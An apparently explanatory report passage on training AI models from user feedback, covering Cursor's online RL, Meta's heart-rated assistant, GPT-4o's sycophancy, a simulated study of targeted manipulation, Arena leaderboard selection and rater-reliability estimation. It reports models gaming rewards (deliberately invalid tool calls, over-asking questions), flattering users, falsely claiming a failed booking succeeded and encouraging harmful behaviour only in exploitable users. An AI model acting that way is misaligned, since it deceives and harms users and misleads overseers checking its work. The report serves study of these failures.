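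Users can only report failures they can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models learn every night from the day's attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could read the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the agent had done what they asked. A program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

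### Accepted, edited and deleted code

Programmers can see much more of the result, and their tools record whether they accept a suggestion, change it, delete it or include it in the finished program.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on their own. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Google's developers had rated only 0.6% of their exchanges with a coding assistant. The developers in *SWE-chat* had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

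Acceptance alone is a weak signal, because a programmer often has to accept code to try it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), Liang, Bairathi and colleagues followed 5,831 suggestions that 1,141 developers had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes, and in 21% of cases the first edit removed the suggestion. Acceptance also varies with things other than the code. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers accept more suggestions in projects with a history of accepting them.

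Edits are more informative, but they need interpretation. In Liang's data, 56% of the recorded edits changed what the code did and 14% improved its quality, for example by fixing a syntax error. Another 10% only adapted the code to the developer's needs, for example by renaming a variable or changing the text a program prints. A training method that treated every edit as a complaint would penalize some nearly perfect suggestions.

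Whether code survives into the finished work is a stricter test. In Baumann's sessions, developers kept 59.4% of the code the agents wrote. The share was 65.0% when the agent wrote practically everything and 55.9% when the two wrote the code together. But an automatic scanner found that the agent-written code introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written code. Developers who leave everything to the agent probably check less, so a high survival rate can be a sign of inattention.

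Approval by a second person would be better evidence, but the records don't always show it. On GitHub, a developer can propose a change for the project's members to review and merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Among the merged changes, the person running the agent had also merged 81% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 84% of those by Claude Code and 95% of those by Cursor.

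### How Cursor trains on its users' behavior

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has described training two of its models on such behavior. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

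0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The company releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, all within about two hours.

Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. In that case, the model improved mostly by making fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps someone trying to concentrate, but it didn't produce many more useful ones.

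*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a similar method for the company's coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of test tasks. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error. Both measures resemble the signals used for training, so they can't show whether the code was better.

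The post describes two ways Composer learned to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, the instructions the agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrectly formatted calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call. Training therefore encouraged it to make them on purpose. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

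Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Meta had the opposite problem with its chatbot characters, where a prediction model trained on users' thumbs ratings undervalued clarifying questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done than in a simulation. If the reward captures what users want, they write, earning more of it must make the model better. But in both cases the reward had failed to capture what users wanted. Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, which the company had to think to track.

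## What happens when a model is trained to earn higher ratings?

When developers train a model to earn higher ratings, the ratings usually go up, but the answers may not improve. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, including behavior that raters or reward models mistakenly score highly. For this reason, Cursor's coding agent learned to make invalid tool calls, and a Meta assistant learned to say goodbye to people who had just said hello.

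### Why a useful measure can fail as a target

If a provider only monitors ratings, and raters badly overrate one answer in a hundred, the average rating hardly changes. But training a model to earn higher ratings makes highly rated answers more common, so the kind they overrate can go from rare to usual.

Suppose a model writes three kinds of answers to the same question, and a reward model scores them out of 10:

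- *Ordinary answers* make up 90% of the total. They deserve a 6 and get a 6.
- *Excellent answers* make up 9%. They deserve a 9 and get a 9.
- *Flattering answers* make up 1%. They deserve a 5 but get a 10.

The average score is 6.31 and the average true quality is 6.26, so the score is accurate enough for monitoring. Suppose the developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

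| Number of answers to choose from | Chance of keeping a flattering one | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.31 | 6.26 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.05 | 7.57 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.63 | 6.46 |
| 300 | 95% | 9.95 | 5.20 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers improves quality, because the winner is usually excellent. With 300 answers, the winner is nearly always flattering, and quality is worse than with no selection at all. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell when quality starts to fall. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when the model has found a specific trick.

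Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, spread over many small steps. Suppose a model writes four answers to each question and learns to reproduce the highest-scoring one exactly. Four rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 256 answers, and 92% of the model's answers are then flattering. Real training changes a model more slowly, and developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from the original. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the score more accurate.

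### Meta's assistant learns to say goodbye

Meta has tried using the same score both to monitor its AI assistant and to train it. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, its researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the assistant would receive a heart, which happens to about 0.1% of replies. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score correlated 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in A/B tests.

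The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. The training also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, using reward models based on annotators' choices. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
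|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts increased as intended, but they were so rare that a 28% rise meant about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The assistant also became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and began ending conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. One trained version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn.

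The researchers considered the middle version a healthy balance and saw no obvious reward hacking in it, but its answers already included "bye" almost three times as often as the original's. The loss of helpfulness was moderate even at the highest weight. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original's answers about 56% of the time. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both trained versions.

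The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. This did little harm while Meta used the predictor only to forecast hearts. As a training target, it gave almost no reward for accuracy, so accuracy depended on the other rewards.

### The failure of version 12

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar failure in Meta's chatbot characters. Before releasing a version, the team calculated its win rate, which is how often a reward model rated its answers higher than the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% with a reward model trained on conversations with real users, but only 43.7% with one trained on conversations with internal testers.

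The A/B test results supported the pessimistic reward model's prediction. Version 12 barely changed how regularly people used the characters (+0.05%) and reduced activity per active user by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised the same two measures by 4.5% and 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed version 12 toward kinds of answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. Version 12's use of emoji had also risen sharply. The team now treats a very high win rate, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, and engagement grew again. But the team also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators, so it's unclear whether the limit was responsible for the growth.

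The reward models behind these win rates learned mainly from paid annotators' choices, including choices about real users' conversations, so Version 12 doesn't test training on users' clicks alone. But Nie and colleagues cite its failure, along with the faults they found in thumbs and other reactions, as a reason to use such signals only to select training examples.

Correcting the reward model doesn't always stop a bad habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, so using emoji couldn't raise the score. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages. They now also clean up the conversations they train on.

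Meta judged version 12 a failure because engagement fell, but engagement isn't the same as quality. Someone may keep chatting because a character is good company, because it keeps misunderstanding them, or because they have nobody else to talk to. Improving engagement can also weaken a model's other abilities. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on a standard math test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. The lower score may not matter in an entertainment product, but it would in a homework assistant.

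Different user signals can reward opposite behavior. Training on hearts made Meta's assistant end conversations too early, while training on whether the user continues would encourage a model to prolong them. Neither signal measures whether the user got what they wanted.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and withdrew it within days. The more serious problem was that, according to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

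The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favorable.

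By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, announce even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

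OpenAI's two statements don't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish the weight of the thumbs reward or compare the update with a version that lacked it. It is also unclear what was new. In the first statement, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, while in the second it says that this update introduced an additional reward based on them.

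In a later account, the choice of version is more to blame than the training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation. The newspaper reported that a version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. OpenAI wrote in its own report that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

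The April update can't have been the only cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored had similar problems, according to the same summary. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, reports that company leaders had already begun receiving emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

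In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the change or say whether thumbs ratings still served as a reward. It said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. If the *Times* account is right, the sycophantic version did well on this kind of measure. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but users may also return because the model flatters them.

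### When only a few users reward bad behavior

OpenAI's users noticed the flattery within days because so many of them received it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to mistreat only the users who reward it for doing so. The experiment used language models to simulate the users.

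The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. The model answered simulated users, and another language model rated the answers from the users' point of view. The researchers then trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. They repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising. The training method works with separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

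At first, all users gave ratings that a model could exploit. The researchers used four settings:

- *Therapy*: Users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Booking*: The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
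- *Advice*: Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later answers higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- *Politics*: The model learned to guess users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Most of this behavior was rare in the original model and appeared within a few rounds.

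The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. In the main experiment, background information at the start of each conversation suggested that the users who rewarded such encouragement were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without that hint, as long as the two groups' backgrounds differed in some way.

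A small minority is enough because the model can treat users differently. A model that encouraged everyone's drug use would lose the approval of 98% of users. But if it can recognize the other 2%, it can encourage only them and gain their approval without losing anyone else's. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't single out the gullible ones.

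Such targeted behavior is also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test before each release. That would help with a model that flatters everyone, but it could miss one that flatters only certain people. Reading the model's reasoning might not help much. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

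Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got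 through.

The simulation shows what this kind of training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how many real people would give such ratings, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behavior. They acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in several other models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, and today's leading models might behave better or exploit users more skillfully.

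Real ratings are also much rarer than simulated ones, which might slow the learning. But if users of a large product rate 1% of 100 million conversations and 2% of those ratings are exploitable, the provider still collects 20,000 exploitable ratings. In Anthropic's study of rated Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions that could distort their judgment, which suggests that some real ratings resemble the simulated ones.

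### Picking the winner by votes

A provider can over-optimize for votes without training on any of them, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the most votes. This is the same kind of choice as keeping the best-scoring of many answers. OpenAI's A/B tests were a small case of this, and Arena makes it possible on a larger scale.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena's main site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google tested ten between January and March. Providers could publish the score of the version they liked and keep the others private. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena and so has an interest in how the site treats competitors.

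Picking the highest score favors versions that were merely lucky. To show this, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

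Picking the best of many versions raises a score only slightly if each version gets enough votes. Arena calculated that the best of 50 tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 52% of votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Chance typically moves a score based on 3,000 votes by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 versions should land a little more than twice that far above the average. Arena points out that this luck disappears as new votes come in. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

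Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains. Their paper gives about 100 points for testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points for testing 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a reply to the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary. But the reply's own simulation uses identical versions, so it measures only luck. Real versions differ, and a provider that tests many of them can also find one that voters truly prefer. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. The confidence intervals barely overlapped, so some of that gap was probably real.

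Arena considers such gains a good thing. In its reply, it says that any substantial increase in score has to come from a better model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it welcomed testing that helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". But a version can also win votes with its style, which limits this defense.

For example, suppose 27 versions differ in quality, in how much voters like their style, and in luck, and that these three factors are unrelated, with typical sizes (standard deviations) of 10, 10 and 6 points. The winning version will score about 31 points above the average one, with about 13 points coming from quality, 13 from style and 5 from luck. Fresh votes will remove the 5 points from luck but not the 13 from style, because new voters like the same style.

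Providers can also train on data they collect from Arena, which makes the selection stronger. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test built from the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when the mixture was 70% Arena data. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it had mostly learned to suit this kind of test. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

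In early April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chosen for votes reached second place on Arena. People who tried the public model wondered why it ranked above others that seemed better. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one. Anyone who picked Maverick because of its rank therefore got a different model from the one voters had liked.

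## How can a rater's reliability be estimated when the right answer is unknown?

A provider can estimate how accurate its raters are from how often they agree with one another, even if it knows none of the right answers. It can then give the better raters more weight. But these estimates depend on raters making mistakes independently, and can rank raters in the wrong order when most raters share a bias.

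### Weighting raters whose accuracy is known

Suppose Ana picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, while Ben and Cleo each do so 60% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right on 32.4% of pairs, only Ana and one other on 43.2%, and only Ben and Cleo on 3.6%. Their majority is therefore right on 79% of pairs, so the provider would do better to ask Ana alone.

The majority does worse because Ben and Cleo can outvote Ana. She is right and both of them are wrong on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of pairs, while the reverse happens on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. Ana is therefore right 80% of the time when both of them disagree with her.

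The same reasoning gives a weight for any rater. If a rater is right with probability p, a vote for answer A is p / (1 − p) times as likely when A is better as when B is better. This ratio is 9 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben and Cleo. If both answers start with even odds, the provider multiplies the ratios of everyone who chose A and divides by the ratios of everyone who chose B. When Ana alone chooses A, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in its favor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater's weight is

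w = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, Ana's weight is 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Shapley and Grofman (1984) explain in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that no other rule is right more often, provided that the raters err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. With these three raters, the rule always picks Ana's answer. Less accurate raters become useful in a larger group. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two raters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and a weighted vote 92.7%, because the weighted vote follows the two better raters when they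 agree and uses the other three to break the tie when they don't.

### The Dawid-Skene method

A provider usually doesn't know how accurate its raters are. It needs the right answers to score them, but to find those answers it needs to know which raters to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the raters' accuracies and the right answers together. One of their examples used five anesthetists' grades of patients' fitness for surgery.

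The method gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy score. For example, a lenient rater might approve 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. This rater's approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because correct answers are only about 1.6 times as likely as wrong ones to be approved. But a rejection is strong evidence that the answer is wrong, because wrong answers are eight times as likely as correct ones to be rejected (40% against 5%).

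The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the right label for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's votes with these labels to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain labels as fractions, until the estimates stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximization, or EM.

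Suppose the provider sees how Ana, Ben and Cleo voted on 100 pairs but doesn't know how accurate they are. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each rater is equally accurate whether the better answer is on the left or the right, so one number per rater can replace the full table. The counts below are what their true accuracies would produce on average.

| Votes | Number of pairs | Estimated chance that the majority is right, after one round | True chance |
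|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 18 | 69% | 20% |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| Cleo disagrees with the other two | 24 | 82% | 90% |

The method starts by treating every majority verdict as right. Ana voted with the majority on 34 + 24 + 24 = 82 pairs, so her first estimated accuracy is 82%. Ben and Cleo each voted with it on 34 + 18 + 24 = 76 pairs, so their first estimates are 76%. Those two estimates are much too high, because Ben and Cleo helped decide which answers counted as right.

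The provider then completes the first round by recalculating the labels. Where Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds that they are right are (0.76 / 0.24)² / (0.82 / 0.18), or about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. Where Ben disagrees, his vote and Cleo's cancel out, and the probability that the majority is right equals Ana's estimated accuracy, 82%.

In the second round, those 18 pairs count as 69% right for Ben and Cleo and 31% right for Ana. Ben's and Cleo's estimates fall to 70% and Ana's to 78%, so her lead grows from six points to nearly nine. From the sixth round on, when Ana disagrees with both of the others, the method treats her choice as more likely to be right. After several hundred rounds, the estimates come close to the true values of 90% for Ana and 60% for Ben and Cleo. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", though a computer can now run these rounds almost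 instantly.

A shortcut shows where the information comes from. If two raters err independently and have accuracies p and q, then

2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ana agrees with Ben on 58 pairs and with Cleo on 58, but Ben and Cleo agree on only 52. The left-hand sides are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For Ana, (2p − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p is 0.9. Her estimate is higher than theirs because Ben and Cleo each agree with her more often than they agree with each other.

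The shortcut also exposes two weaknesses. If Ben and Cleo had agreed on 54 pairs instead of 52, Ana's estimated accuracy would have been 78%, so 100 pairs are far too few for a firm estimate. Because 0.64 also has a negative square root, the votes fit equally well if Ana is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. The provider therefore has to assume that its raters are mostly better than chance.

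Estimating raters' reliability without knowing the right answers normally requires at least three raters. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain that for yes-or-no judgments, two raters produce three independent counts, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates per rater and the share of items that are truly positive. With three raters, there are seven independent counts and seven unknowns.

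Walter and Irwig applied the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Walter and Irwig estimated from the readers' verdicts alone that 5.4% of the men had it, and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. The standard errors on the three miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. A provider will have the same difficulty estimating how often its raters miss a rare kind of error.

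### Extending the method to pairwise votes

Many pairwise votes compare answers of similar quality, where even a careful rater will often disagree with others. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for close contests but treats all raters alike. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a number η for each rater, the probability that the rater follows the true order of a pair. In their model, called Crowd-BT,

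P(rater prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

where the probabilities on the right come from the Bradley-Terry formula. If A's score is one point higher than B's, a rater with η = 1 prefers A 73% of the time, one with η = 0.8 does so 64% of the time, and one with η = 0.5 is tossing a coin. A rater with η = 0 reverses the order and prefers A only 27% of the time. The provider estimates the scores and the η values together, again by alternating between them.

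If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50% whatever η is. Votes on evenly matched answers therefore barely affect the estimate of a rater's reliability, while a vote for a much worse answer lowers it. The model ignores the votes of raters who click at random and reverses the votes of raters who have misread the instructions or are deliberately voting the wrong way.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 4,000 simulated votes by 100 raters. When the raters followed the true order 67% of the time on average, but varied widely in how often they did so, Crowd-BT put 87% of pairs of items in the right order, compared with 80% for the ordinary formula. The gain was smaller with real people. In that test, 624 crowdworkers compared the reading difficulty of 491 documents whose school grade level was already known. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly and the ordinary formula 68.2%.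 Crowd-BT estimated that about half of these workers were practically perfect, so there were few bad raters to correct for.

Crowd-BT is still a standard baseline for newer methods, for example in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). But such methods are hard to apply to a product's users, because each user normally rates only their own conversations. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that a platform can't freely send users' prompts to other raters to get repeated judgments. The paper instead models how users choose between two answers and fits the model with EM.

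A public comparison site has more data for judging each voter, because voters who never see the same question still compare the same models. It could fit Crowd-BT with one score per model, and a voter who kept choosing models that everyone else ranks low would get a low η. This test would be crude, because a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, and it would be almost useless for judging votes between nearly tied models.

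### Reliability estimates in model training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the Dawid-Skene method to prepare training data for language models. For each pair of answers, a rater could prefer A, prefer B or call a tie, so each rater's table had nine entries. The method estimated the raters' tables and the most probable verdict on every pair. The researchers dropped pairs whose most probable verdict was a tie.

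They also gave each remaining pair a weight that depended on how strongly its more reliable raters agreed. With four equally reliable raters, the published formula gives a weight of 0.88 to a unanimous pair, 0.59 to a three-to-one pair and 0.50 to an evenly split pair. In one example, four raters all preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, but split two to two over advice on keeping food warm. The method still picked a winner for the food advice, but training put less weight on that pair.

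The study used two sets of human judgments. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each judged by four of 227 annotators. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs with up to six judgments each, but it doesn't identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first judgment on a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but because each position combines judgments from different people, its score doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

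The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO, SimPO and IPO, three existing methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The baseline was the same training with labels from a simple vote, also without ties. The table shows some of the win rates on ArenaHard.

| Data, model and training method | Before training | Simple vote | Reliability estimates |
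|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama, DPO | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, DPO | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, SimPO | 74.4% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, DPO | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, SimPO | 36.9% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

Using the reliability estimates raised 32 of 36 test scores, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. Some of the largest increases came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. In the last row, the new method recovered much of the loss, but the model was still worse than before any training.

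Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the new labels alone gave 45.4%, while the weights alone gave 42.5%, slightly below the baseline. The size of the gain is uncertain because the result ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% when one setting in the weighting formula was changed.

It is also unclear how much the estimates of individual raters' reliability contributed. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the simple vote, which left fewer disputed pairs in its training data. Huang and colleagues compared it with a simpler filter that removed judgments annotators had marked as unsure. The filter reached 45.2%, but it removed only 4% of the judgments. A better comparison would drop as many disputed pairs as the new method did, without estimating anyone's reliability.

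### Raters who have rated only a few times

MultiPref's annotators had an average reliability score of 0.65, and a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of the low scorers had judged very few pairs, so their scores were weak evidence of their ability.

A high score based on only a few ratings is just as misleading. A user who has been right three times out of three has a raw accuracy p of 100%, which makes the weight log(p / (1 − p)) infinite. This user would outvote any number of experienced raters who had each made even one mistake.

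The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate toward the average for all raters. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on average. The provider can describe its expectation for a new rater with a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which has the same effect as crediting everyone with ten imaginary ratings, seven right and three wrong. After k correct ratings out of m, the estimate is

(7 + k) / (10 + m)

| Correct ratings | Raw accuracy | Shrunken estimate | Weight |
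|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 | 1.20 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 37/40 ≈ 0.93 | 2.51 |

Three ratings barely change the estimate, while 30 outweigh the starting assumption. A user with three correct ratings gets slightly more weight than a newcomer. A user with three wrong ratings keeps a small positive weight, because a decent rater can easily be wrong three times.

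*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proved that the weights in the last column, the log of (7 + k) / (3 + m − k), give the best possible decisions if the Beta distribution describes the raters correctly. In a simulation with five raters, these weights beat weights based on raw accuracy throughout. The raw-accuracy weights needed about 60 known results per rater before they beat a crude, cautious formula. In a second simulation, where the assumed distribution didn't match the raters, the raw-accuracy weights performed best after about 13 results.

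The number of imaginary ratings should depend on how much raters differ. If nearly all of them are right between 65% and 75% of the time, a newcomer's first few ratings should affect the estimate of their reliability even less than they do under Beta(7, 3). A provider can estimate this spread from people who rate often, but occasional raters may have a different average reliability.

The formula also works inside the Dawid-Skene method, where the provider has probabilities instead of known results. If a user's three choices have 90%, 80% and 60% chances of being right, they count as 2.3 correct ratings, and the user's estimated reliability is 9.3 / 13, or 0.72.

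### When most raters share a bias

Suppose an expert and four ordinary raters judge 100 answers. All five agree on 80 of the answers and are right. The other 20 answers are wrong but sound confident, so the four ordinary raters approve them. The expert checks the facts and rejects them.

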